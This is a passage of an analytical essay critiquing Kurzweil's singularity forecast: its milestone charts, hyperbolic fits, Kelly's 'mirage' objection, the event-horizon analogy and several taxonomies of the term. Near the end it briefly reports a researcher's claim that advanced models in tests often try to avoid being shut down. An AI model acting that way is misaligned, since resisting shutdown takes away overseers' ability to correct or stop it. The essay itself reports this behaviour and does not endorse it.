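Even the past acceleration depends on the choice of events. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations, although anyone could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. On that basis, the ancestry of cows shows as many innovations as ours over the first few billion years of the graph.

Kurzweil's source notes, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite specialist papers for the dates, such as one on carbon particles in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old. These papers can establish when an event happened, but not whether it belongs on a list of the twenty or so most important events in history.

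The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) explains how list-makers could produce the straight line without noticing. Someone living in 1600 would have named many great events from the previous hundred years. A list-maker today reduces them to "the Reformation", but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet for the twentieth century. To cover billions of years and still include recent events, people tend to use a timeline marked 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on, and spread their events evenly along it. When events are evenly spaced on such a timeline, each one's age is a fixed multiple of the next one's. The time between events is then proportional to how long ago they happened, which produces Kurzweil's straight line.

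The line is also hard to avoid because the wait for the next event can't be longer than the time from the current event to the present. If each wait were a random fraction of that time, between 10% and 90%, a list covering the same span as Modis's would still fit a straight line on logarithmic axes with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. On ordinary axes, the Modis data has an R² of only 0.7, according to the blog post. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) calls such charts "extraordinarily forgiving", since doubling or halving a value barely moves its point. On an axis covering nine powers of ten, doubling a value moves its point by only a thirtieth of the axis's length.

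The acceleration could still be real. As the Technology Liberation Front post acknowledges, human technology obviously changes faster than species evolve, and recent technology has changed faster than technology did thousands of years ago. This was clear without the graph. The graph is supposed to add a single smooth trend from the first cells to the personal computer, but the people who compiled the lists of events could have created that trend themselves.

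### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil answers that many observers, using different criteria, arrive at the same trend. If fifteen people had independently chosen events and dates, their agreement would be good evidence that the trend didn't come from any one person's quirks. Modis printed the thirteen lists he used, so readers can check whether they are independent.

Modis's own list is one of the thirteen, and he writes that the other twelve influenced it to some extent. Kurzweil's chart of fifteen includes two entries under Modis's name. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied a list of events without dates, and Modis added the dates. He also assigned the exact dates in Sagan's list and the museum's.

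Three of the other lists cover human ancestry and contribute 60 dates, all from the last 60 million years, or about 1.5% of the history of life. Combining them with lists about the whole universe makes events crowd together as the timeline nears the appearance of humans, whether or not evolution sped up. Similar lists about the ancestry of cows would fill the same period with different events.

The lists are thinnest for modern times. Apart from entries for the present, seven of the twelve outside lists have nothing from the last 10,000 years. Only Boyer's and Sagan's have anything from the last 300, and Sagan puts all of modern science and technology into a single entry dated to the present. Modis says he added his own list partly because he needed data on the twentieth century. So although Kurzweil's chart uses fifteen lists, its data for the period that matters most to a forecast comes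 largely from Modis.

Some of the lists don't show steady acceleration. One, from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, dates fish to 500 million years ago, land plants and animals to 400 million, coal swamps to 300 million, dinosaurs and birds to 200 million, flowering plants to 100 million and humans to 2 million. Modis himself notes that important events came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, and again during the twentieth century. Such stretches are easy to overlook on a logarithmic graph that runs from billions of years to decades.

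Modis produced the canonical milestones by choosing widening time intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates, then counting each cluster as one milestone. As Kurzweil says, this removes much of the disagreement between the lists. But it also spaces the milestones fairly evenly on a logarithmic timeline, and that even spacing produces the straight line.

More lists of the same kind would not settle the matter, because independent authors can share a bias. Those who compiled the existing lists all lived at about the same time, belonged to the same species and knew more about recent events than distant ones. A better test would apply a fixed rule for choosing events to every period and to lineages other than ours.

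### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher on long-term history, took the milestones more seriously and asked which curve they follow. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each wait into a rate of milestones per year and looked for the hyperbola that came closest. The result was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the rate and t is the calendar year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil printed a diagram of the function 1/x a few pages after his graph without noticing that they have the same shape.

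The fit has an R² of 0.9989. The table compares some of the waits in Modis's data with those the formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next milestone (years) | Wait by the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
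| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The formula fits the data well on a scale of billions of years, although it misses some of the waits between milestones by a third or more. Korotayev is therefore right that these milestones follow a hyperbola, not an exponential. It is less certain that the curve reflects a real pattern in the world, since anyone who chose events spaced evenly along a logarithmic timeline would get the same curve.

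He thinks it is very informative, because a second list gave almost the same result. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled about twenty turning points in the history of life and civilization without knowing of Modis's work. The two lists share no sources, and many of their events differ. Yet the best-fitting hyperbola for Panov's list has 1.9 in the numerator instead of 2.1, becomes infinite in 2027 instead of 2029, and has an R² of 0.9991. This is much better evidence of independence than Kurzweil's fifteen lists provide.

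But the similarity is less surprising than it looks. Any list of events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline gives a hyperbola. The numerator depends mainly on how many events the author lists, and both men included between twenty and thirty. Someone who listed twice as many would roughly halve the waits between events and double the numerator.

The singularity's date depends almost entirely on the last few events. Moving it from 2029 to 2045 would change the wait that the formula predicts after the invention of writing by 0.3%, far less than the typical error. With the numerator fixed at 2.054, the Industrial Revolution alone gives a date of 2032, modern physics gives 2003, and the DNA and transistor milestone gives 2042. Panov, who used another method on his own list of milestones, got 2004. So the milestones can't date a singularity to within a few decades, even if they do point to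 one.

Korotayev does not expect a singularity. He interprets the date as a sign that the old pattern is ending, after which the pace of change will slow, and he believes the slowing began in the 1970s. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, also expects a slowdown, because he finds that milestones from fire to AI fit the bell-shaped rate of an S-curve. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, no longer sees acceleration all the way back, because he finds that development in the universe slowed for a few billion years in its early history. This conflicts with the single law that Modis assumed had governed complexity since the Big Bang.

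### The population that should have become infinite

Korotayev expects a slowdown mainly because of what happened to another hyperbola. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a world population equation in *Science*. It had the form C/(T − t), with an exponent of 0.99 on the denominator, and it closely matched estimates for the years 1 to 1958. The best-fitting value of T was 2026.87, so they titled the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

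Korotayev rounds the equation to 215 billion divided by (2027 − t). The table compares its results with United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2015 | 18 | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 108 | 8.2 |

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. Population growth reached about 2% a year in the 1960s, then slowed as people had fewer children, and is now below 1%. The hyperbola matched estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996, but it began to fail little more than a decade after the paper appeared. Korotayev says that von Foerster and his colleagues never meant that the population could become infinite. Their equation implied that a pattern many centuries old would soon have to end, and it did, about fifty years before the date in the title.

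This shows that a close fit to the past guarantees little about the future, but it does not show that technology must slow down too. That would require the two hyperbolas to have a common cause. Korotayev proposes that they do, because more people produce more inventions, and inventions such as farming allow more people to live. Dividing his formula for milestones by the formula for population gives a nearly constant rate of about one milestone per century for every billion people. The blog post on list-makers also suggested population growth to explain the last two thousand years, though population growth cannot explain milestones that predate humans.

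If the rate per person stayed the same, 8.3 billion people would produce a milestone about every twelve or thirteen years, and the pace would stop rising once the population stopped growing. This limit does not apply to Kurzweil's forecast because he expects machines to do the inventing, and their number can grow much faster than the human population.

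## Kevin Kelly's objection that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly argues that if technology keeps growing exponentially forever, a singularity will always seem about to happen and will never arrive. The population equation failed because growth slowed, but Kelly's objection to Kurzweil does not depend on a slowdown. He made it in the 2006 essay that Kurzweil answered, and reposted the essay on The Technium in 2026 because people still believed they were entering a singularity. A new note at the top calls it "an ongoing illusion", but the argument is almost identical to the one in the older copy on The Technium.

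Kelly doubts that a singularity would make anyone immortal, and he is not sure that people are clever enough to start one. He points out that a chimp is far smarter than an ant but cannot build a mind smarter than its own. To start an endless series of smarter machines, people would have to build a machine that could itself build a smarter one, and Kelly says that their ability to do this is an assumption. Kurzweil replied that chimps fall just short because they have smaller brains and thumbs that handle tools badly, whereas people can already model parts of their own brains. Neither man had direct evidence in 2006, but AI companies now use their models to help develop better ones, which weakens Kelly's second objection.

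His other objections are about how growth looks to the people living through it, so they apply directly to Kurzweil's definition.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve plotted on ordinary axes up to the present day looks nearly flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the end. Kelly argues that a plot ending on any earlier day would have looked the same. He calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

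Philip Winston drew a set of graphs to illustrate Kelly's objection, and Kelly added them to the essay. In the first, progress rises to a seemingly vertical singularity thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the same curve by ten years. The stretch that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks vertical at the new right-hand edge. The same thing happens each time he adds ten years. If the quantity doubles every year, ten more years make the curve 1,024 times as tall. If both graphs were printed ten centimetres high, the whole first curve would fit into the bottom tenth of a millimetre of the second.

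The proof takes one line. Let f(t) = 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Moving s years along the curve gives

f(t + s) = 2^(s/d) × f(t).

The factor 2^(s/d) is the same for every t, so the curve around 2045 is the curve around 2005 with every height multiplied by the same number. Relabelling the vertical axis makes the two identical. If the curve turned from flat to steep at one date, it would do so at every other date too.

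Kurzweil nevertheless relies on such a turning point, which he calls the "knee of the curve". He defines it in *The Six Epochs* as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and writes that both the paradigm-shift rate and the capacity of information technology were beginning to reach it in 2005. He marks the knee on a graph whose axes run from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 160, without units. In March 2025 he told an audience at MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry conference, "We're at the knee of the curve", according to the transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). By his own figures, computing power per dollar had grown more than ten-thousandfold between the two statements.

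The curve appears to have a knee because of where the graph's edges are. Suppose the graph is square and its top is the curve's final value. The line looks flat until its slope reaches 45 degrees, and steep after that. On a graph that covers ten doublings, the change comes about 2.8 doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is.

| Quantity | Period on the graph | Apparent knee |
|---|---|---|
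| Doubles every year | 1995 to 2005 | 2002 |
| Doubles every year | 2015 to 2025 | 2022 |
| Doubles every year | 2035 to 2045 | 2042 |
| Doubles every ten years | 1905 to 2005 | 1977 |
| Doubles every ten years | 1925 to 2025 | 1997 |
| Doubles every ten years | 1945 to 2045 | 2017 |

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, Kurzweil could have drawn a graph from 1933 to 2033, with its knee in 2005, or one from 1953 to 2053, with its knee in 2025.

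If the knee is defined as the point where the curve bends most sharply, its position depends on the units. For a quantity that doubles every year, counting in thousands instead of ones moves the knee ten years later. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, so it has no knee.

The same objection applies to a remark in a Long Now (2005) summary of one of Kurzweil's talks, that the later doublings are "where the ferocious action is". By Kurzweil's figures, the last ten years of the century bring as much progress as the ninety before them. But on an exponential curve each doubling adds about as much as everything before it, so the last doubling looks dramatic wherever the graph ends.

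Kelly also makes a mistake in explaining Drum's extended version of the "Countdown" graph. He writes that exponential growth gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, but it does so only when the time axis is linear. The straight line on the "Countdown" graph is a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, goes to infinity at a specific date. The error doesn't affect Kelly's argument about ordinary axes, which doesn't depend on that graph.

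### Curves with a date of their own

Kelly's argument covers only growth with a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changes, the line bends on a logarithmic scale, and relabelling the axis doesn't remove the bend. In a February 2026 Hacker News discussion of the essay from The Technium, one user objected that Kelly had attacked a straw man, since economic growth has sped up over history rather than staying at a constant rate. Another thought that the singularity had already happened in the late 1700s, when a slow, nearly steady economy began to grow exponentially, and that everyone since has taken that growth for normal.

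Kurzweil's book contains evidence for the same objection, although he does not use it that way. He writes that exponential trends a thousand years ago were so flat that they looked like no trend at all, so people expected the future to resemble the present. If progress had doubled every decade then, a fifty-year-old would have lived through five doublings, however low the starting level. People saw little change because the growth rate was much lower, so Kelly is wrong that a singularity has seemed imminent for millions of years.

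It is harder to get a special future date from Kurzweil's formula for computing, in which the doubling time falls by less than half, from 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2045. In an October 2024 interview, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, Peter Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said no, growth would be exponential, which would only seem similar because it gets faster and faster. Kelly's argument is about this kind of growth.

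Other forecasters expect more than exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, finds that growth toward a vertical line is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for one round of self-improvement to fall rapidly toward zero. Some curves also grow faster than exponentials without ever reaching a vertical line. On those curves, later dates differ from earlier ones, but none is the date of a singularity.

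A half-joking post from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, looked for a date at which AI progress would become infinite. It fitted hyperbolas, which go to infinity at a finite date, to five measures of progress, including test scores and the number of words a dollar buys. A straight line fitted four of the measures better. For the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, the hyperbola went to infinity on a Tuesday in 2034. The post admits that this count measures researchers' excitement more than the machines' progress.

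### Kurzweil's threshold

Kurzweil did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that growth is "explosive once the curve reaches transformative levels". He gave the example of the early Internet, whose growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 mattered to few people, while its growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

The two curves differ in the number of nodes per person. With five or six billion people alive, 80,000 nodes is one for about every 65,000 people, and 80 million is one for every 75. Multiplying the vertical axis by a thousand makes the curves match, but Kelly's rescaling fails because it doesn't change the human population, which acts as a fixed, or nearly fixed, threshold.

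This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that doublings must all matter equally because they look the same. It is a weaker defence of the definition, because the Internet passed its threshold in the late 1990s without seeming to grow infinitely fast. It kept doubling about once a year, which people found impressive and somewhat confusing.

An exponential trend also doesn't always reach a transformative level just by continuing. In a second post on the singularity for CITP, Ed Felten plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onward in Elo points, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years. Each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Felten thinks designing smarter machines may work the same way. Chess programs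 did pass the best human players during that time, so linear improvement can still cross an important threshold without looking explosive.

Suppose Kurzweil's threshold is a rate of progress beyond which people cannot keep up. The table shows when progress would reach various rates if the rate doubled every decade from 2000.

| Time needed for a year of progress at the 2000 rate | Multiple of the 2000 rate | Date |
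|---|---|---|
| A month | 12 | 2036 |
| A week | 52 | 2057 |
| A day | 365 | 2085 |
| An hour | 8,766 | 2131 |
| A minute | 525,960 | 2190 |

Every row describes the same curve. Halving the time in the first column moves the date by ten years, and choosing an hour instead of a month moves it by 95 years. Kurzweil's definition, "so fast that it looks infinite", doesn't specify a number, so it gives no way to choose between the rows.

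The threshold that best fits Kurzweil's date may be one he never proposed, a twentieth century's worth of technical change every year. He equates the whole century to twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, so the world would have to progress twenty times as fast as it did in 2000, which under the rule would happen in about 2043. One Hacker News commenter suggested a similar yardstick, progress on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within a single human lifetime. Either would change people's lives enormously. But historians can describe the twentieth century quite well, and a person who had to absorb it in one year would probably feel overwhelmed but not think it had happened infinitely fast.

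Another commenter proposed a threshold closer to Kurzweil's meaning: the rate of progress at which humanity, even collectively, can no longer process new developments. He argued that beyond this point progress might as well be infinite, and that only automated research could make it that fast. The idea is clear, but nobody has measured the rate.

People who agree about the curve can therefore disagree about the date if they use different thresholds for the singularity. Diamandis, whose threshold was the point where prediction fails, asked Kurzweil why the singularity should wait until 2045 if AI would match humans by 2029 and nobody would be able to predict anything by 2035. Kurzweil answered that the AI of the 2030s would seem remarkable but would be like having more humans. He reserves the word "singularity" for a millionfold expansion of people's own intelligence.

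Kurzweil could reduce the problem by applying the threshold to computing power, which grows much faster. The range from a month to an hour is a factor of about 730. A quantity that doubles every year grows by that factor in nine and a half years, so a badly chosen threshold would shift the date by a decade at most. However, in his 2005 definition Kurzweil says the rate of technological change will look infinite, and computing power is a different quantity.

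A further difficulty is that people mostly notice proportional changes, as Kevin Kenny noted in a comment on Felten's first post for Princeton CITP. A clerk might take a minute to make a ledger entry, an adding machine cuts that to a couple of seconds, and a punched-card tabulator makes a hundred entries a second. These were huge changes, but another hundred operations a second would pass unnoticed on a machine that already does billions. If people judge technology as a whole in this way, progress that doubles every decade will always look like growth of about 7% a year, whether in 1945 or 2045. A threshold would have to depend on something that does not grow with technology, such as the number of pages a person can read in a day.

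### Who would see the rupture

Kelly considers his last objection the most important. He believes that great transitions happen, but that people cannot see them from within. A neuron would experience the growth of a mind as a slow gathering of more neurons. Language was also such a transition, and Kelly retells a friend's story about a caveman at a campfire 100,000 years ago who tries to tell the others that they are all talking. They don't know what he means. Kelly expects that life will go on feeling ordinary over the next hundred years, and that people will only slowly realize that the rules have changed.

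Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes something similar in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. He asked readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years had actually been like. He also wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very quickly start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel.

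Altman's essay supports Kelly on how five years of rapid change felt to many people. But Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month, and says the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". Those rates would be 10 and 120 times the pace of 2025. Under Kurzweil's rule, progress as a whole would not reach them until about 2058 and 2094, so the calm of 2020 to 2025 is poor evidence of how people would experience them. Altman also runs a company that benefits if the public expects the change to be manageable.

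Kelly's examples are weak for a different reason. Language presumably took so many generations to develop that nobody lived through much of the change, and neurons don't perceive anything. The caveman's friends had no word for the change, whereas people today have been arguing about the singularity for decades. In November 2026 Scott Aaronson watched AI solve major problems in his own field and felt that he was seeing the start of a singularity. He might be wrong about that, but he noticed the change while it was happening.

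In 2026 a reader told Kelly that a transition has little to do with speed, since water heats smoothly and then boils. Kelly agreed, admitting that he had conflated exponential growth with a sudden change in how the world works, and said that the sudden change could come "any day now". This leaves him close to Kurzweil, who told him in 2006 that the singularity is not a discrete event and wrote in his questions and answers that the world would reach it through "a great many small steps". Both men now expect smooth growth to transform the world. They still differ over whether anyone will see a rupture, and under Kurzweil's forecasts few people would be able to see one.

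People looking ahead from before the singularity see a nearly vertical curve, but according to Winston's graphs, people have always seen one. People who merge with machines keep up with progress, so it looks ordinary to them. Kurzweil's 2005 book says the remaining group, people who stay biological, will see a rupture, although he had said in an earlier talk that they would hardly notice the singularity. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now while some "plug in". Kurzweil said in his Barcelona talk that smartphones already extend their owners' brains. If so, few adults in rich countries are entirely unenhanced.

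Some people would probably fall between those who keep pace with technology and those who accept no upgrades. Suppose technology doubles in power every year, while a cautious person accepts upgrades that double their abilities every two years. After a decade, technology has grown 1,024-fold and the person 32-fold, so the person has fallen behind by a factor of 32. They would eventually lose track of technological progress, but later than someone with no upgrades. In a society full of such people, ruptures would occur on many different dates.

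The best answer on Kurzweil's behalf is that nobody has to see the rupture. He can define the singularity as progress that would look infinitely fast to an unenhanced person who tried to follow it, whether or not anyone tries. Ultrasound is defined in the same way, as sound too high for people to hear. Nothing special happens to the air at the boundary, about 20,000 vibrations a second, and bats hear well above it. The word would keep its meaning even if everyone had a hearing implant, because it refers to what an unaided ear could pick up. Kelly's objection that the singularity recedes like a mirage applies only to observers who advance with the technology. It doesn't apply to Kurzweil's imaginary observer, who stays unenhanced however many people merge with machines.

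Scientists found the limit of hearing by playing tones to people. To find a similar limit for progress, they would need to measure how much new technology a person can take in each year, and the answer would surely vary more than hearing does. In 2026, Aaronson had trouble keeping up with theoretical computer science, but someone following new kitchen appliances would have had no trouble.

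## The comparison with a black hole's event horizon

In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil fell back on comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon. In this second sense, the singularity is a part of the future that people cannot understand from where they are now. This is different from the amount of new technology a person can take in each year, which is a limit on speed.

The speed of a change doesn't determine how easy it is to understand. The Arpanet grew fast, but anyone could predict its size a year ahead because the number of computers on it doubled every year. Suppose, though, that an amateur played chess by post against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, at one move a year. Even with that much time to think, the amateur would often fail to guess the computer's next move.

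Vinge accepted a similar distinction between how fast progress is and whether people can understand it. In a 1998 collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Robin Hanson quotes him as allowing that people might understand a future in which someone merely speeds up "a human-equivalent mind". If Kurzweil's scientists thought a million times faster than today's but no better, their progress could look infinitely fast and still make sense to anyone with time to study it.

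Faster progress does reduce how many years ahead forecasters can see, though. Suppose they can foresee at most twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate. If the rate doubles every decade, they could see twelve and a half years ahead in 2000 and will see about ten months ahead in 2045. The range keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so speed alone doesn't produce a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything.

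### What a black hole does to light and clocks

Kurzweil told Kelly that densities at an event horizon are not infinite, but "merely large enough" to make it difficult to see past. He is right that they are finite, but they don't have to be large. Dividing a black hole's mass by the volume of a sphere the size of its horizon gives about 2 × 10^19 kilograms per cubic metre for a black hole as heavy as the sun. For the one in the galaxy M87, which is as heavy as 6.5 billion suns, it gives less than half a kilogram per cubic metre, which is less dense than air. The horizon is where gravity stops light from moving outward. This correction helps Kurzweil, because a horizon can block all signals without anything extreme at the boundary.

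The comparison fails on how fast events appear to happen. A distant observer who watches a clock fall into a black hole sees it slow down. If the clock started from rest far away, it seems to run at half speed when it is four horizon radii from the centre, and at about 1/200 of normal speed when it is 1% outside the horizon. The observer never sees it cross the horizon. Kurzweil's unenhanced human is instead supposed to see events speed up as the singularity approaches.

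To see other clocks speed up, an observer has to hover close to the horizon and look outward. To someone hovering six millimetres above the horizon of a black hole as heavy as the sun, the distant universe would seem to run a million times faster, the same speed-up as that of Kurzweil's scientists. But the horizon hides only what is below it, so that observer has a clear view of the events that are speeding up. Neither observer, then, gets both the extreme speed and the blocked view that Kurzweil wants from the singularity.

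A horizon in space also differs from one in time. People find out what the future holds by waiting for it, but an observer who waits outside a black hole never finds out what happens inside. No signal reaches the present from any part of the future, even tomorrow, so Kurzweil means a limit on what people can work out in advance from what they know now.

The part of the comparison that survives is its dependence on the observer. An undated blog post, *The event horizon is near*, argues that Kurzweil's singularity would be better named an event horizon. To a fixed observer outside, the horizon looks like a singularity, while to someone falling in it always seems to lie further down. In the same way, people who merge with machines would keep finding progress ordinary while those who stayed behind lost sight of them. (The post adds that gravity tears apart anyone who gets near a horizon, but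 at one as large as M87's a traveller would feel nothing unusual.)

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a similar comparison in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him saying that someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon", although "everything still seems the same as before". This is close to Kelly's view that people cannot see a great transition from within, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil's description of the singularity as a rupture in the fabric of history.

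### Dated predictions about a hidden period

Kurzweil says the singularity is hard to see past, but he describes what comes after it in detail. He gives the price of computing and the capacity of the machines in 2045, and his fitted formula can be extended to 2100.

In his 2006 defence, Kurzweil argues that seeing past a horizon is "difficult rather than impossible", for two reasons. The first is that black holes give off faint radiation, which is probably entangled with events inside, so some information may get out. Forecasting has no counterpart to this, because no information from 2050 reaches the present. The second, a version of his 2001 argument about abstraction, is that people can use their intelligence to infer what they cannot observe.

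Physics supports the second reason. Physicists can calculate that anyone who crosses the horizon of a black hole as heavy as the sun will reach the centre within about 15 millionths of a second, though no signal could get out to confirm it. They rely on general relativity, a theory they have tested many times outside black holes. Kurzweil relies on the law of accelerating returns, and the technological record behind it comes entirely from progress that humans made. He expects machines to match people by 2029, so the last sixteen years of his trend to 2045 depend on the law still holding after machines take over much of the work.

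Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are safer than others because they depend only on overall trends. An insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and a forecaster can similarly predict the price of computing without knowing what people will use it for. Predicting what minds far more capable than ours will want, or how it will feel to be one, requires much more than extending a trend.

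Vinge's view was stricter. According to Hanson, he called the singularity "an opaque wall across the future" and compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. The comparison implies that better data would not help. But Vinge did not hold this position consistently. In a reply that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list in September 1998, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which is close to Kurzweil's "difficult". In a passage Hanson quoted when answering him, Vinge also admitted that he liked to speculate about the world beyond the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

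Hanson thought the goldfish comparison failed because people can think abstractly and goldfish apparently cannot. He therefore saw little reason to think that a more capable mind would be impossible to explain to people. Groups of people also understand systems that no member understands alone. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. Hal Finney argued in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

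The mathematics of 2026 gives Hanson some support. Experts who could not keep up with the new proofs fell weeks or years behind, whereas a goldfish can never learn algebra. However, the proofs address questions that humans asked, in a language that humans invented, so they are a fairly easy test of his view.

Bostrom separated predicting a future from imagining what it is like to live in it. In his contribution to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he wrote that people may never know how a posthuman's pleasures feel but could still predict much of its behaviour. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that forecasters could start from the builders' values, because these would largely determine what the world became. This works only if the machines have the values their builders intended.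 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, says in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* that in tests the most advanced models frequently try to avoid being shut down, which their builders presumably did not intend.

Kurzweil can therefore escape the contradiction by claiming only that the future beyond 2045 is difficult to understand, since he can then consistently make predictions about it. But the future has always been difficult to understand. One contributor to the 1998 collection thought that nobody had a relevant model of how modern civilization develops, and that for most people the point of unpredictability "has already arrived". The contributor preferred the term "Concept Horizon", for a horizon that depends on the observer and keeps moving. Such a horizon is real, but it is no reason to single out 2045.

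### How critics sorted the meanings

In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom proposed calling the unpredictable future "the horizon" and saving "singularity" for the burst of change itself, whether or not anyone could predict its result. He worried that the idea of an unpredictable future encouraged people to stop thinking.

A year later, Bostrom distinguished three claims that writers had treated as one. Verticality is the claim that technology will advance extremely fast, Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create minds greater than human, and Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. If only the first two came true, it was therefore unclear whether there would have been no singularity or Vinge would have been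 wrong about what it was like. Bostrom doubted the third claim and called it "a mental block". He pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" for three ideas that Bostrom separates. His 2001 sentence about infinite speed describes Verticality from a human point of view. The event horizon comparison is a weaker form of Unpredictability, and the 2024 definition, in which people expand their intelligence by merging with AI, is closest to Superintelligence. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

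Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The table lists the strong claims.

| School | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones fairly precisely | Kurzweil, among others |
| Event horizon | Nobody can predict what minds smarter than human will do | Vinge |
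| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve themselves surge far past human level, at the pace of transistors | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. Change speeds up further change, technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still. But Yudkowsky says the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 means predicting the work of minds that the second school calls unpredictable. The same forecast contradicts the third school, which expects progress to leave the old curve as soon as those minds start working at their own speed. The second and third schools conflict too, since the third predicts a surge to superintelligence after machines pass humans, when the second says prediction is no longer possible.

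Kurzweil borrows from all three schools. He needs the first school's smooth curves to get his date, the second school's horizon to explain the name, and the third school's self-improving machines to get progress faster than human thought. He can combine them only by weakening the second and third, so that some prediction beyond the horizon is possible and self-improving machines still progress along the smooth curve.

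*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings of "singularity": accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to new forms of organization, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point where growth starts to slow, and infinite progress. Sandberg places Kurzweil under accelerating change and Vinge under the prediction horizon. Only infinite progress, in which a rate goes to infinity in finite time, is a literal singularity, and Sandberg writes that "few, if any" consider it plausible.

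His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe would end in a state of infinite information. The universe would reach that state in finite time by physical clocks but only after infinite subjective time, so no one would experience an "after". Yudkowsky's self-improving researchers have the same property.

Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the subject as physically impossible. Critics who refute infinite growth are attacking a position that hardly anyone holds, though Kurzweil invites the confusion by using "infinite" to describe how growth looks.

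Sandberg also describes a singularity without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below it. People are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own, so they notice little until the machines come near human level, and then seem to see a sudden leap. For illustration, Sandberg models apparent intelligence as an exponential of real intelligence, though nobody has measured this relationship. If the machines gain one unit a year for ten years, their apparent intelligence grows 22,000-fold, and 63% of the final figure appears in the last year. The model shows that progress could look explosive to humans even if its real speed never changed, a possibility Kurzweil's growth curves leave out.

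### Altman's two announcements in 2026

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December, he said on another podcast that we are "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, the second statement means that the singularity had not yet begun, which contradicts the first.

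Altman had already written in his 2025 essay that "we are past the event horizon". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI's help with AI research was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves itself. If Altman meant the black hole comparison seriously, the first and last of the three statements are consistent, because a falling traveller crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity, but the July statement doesn't fit with them.

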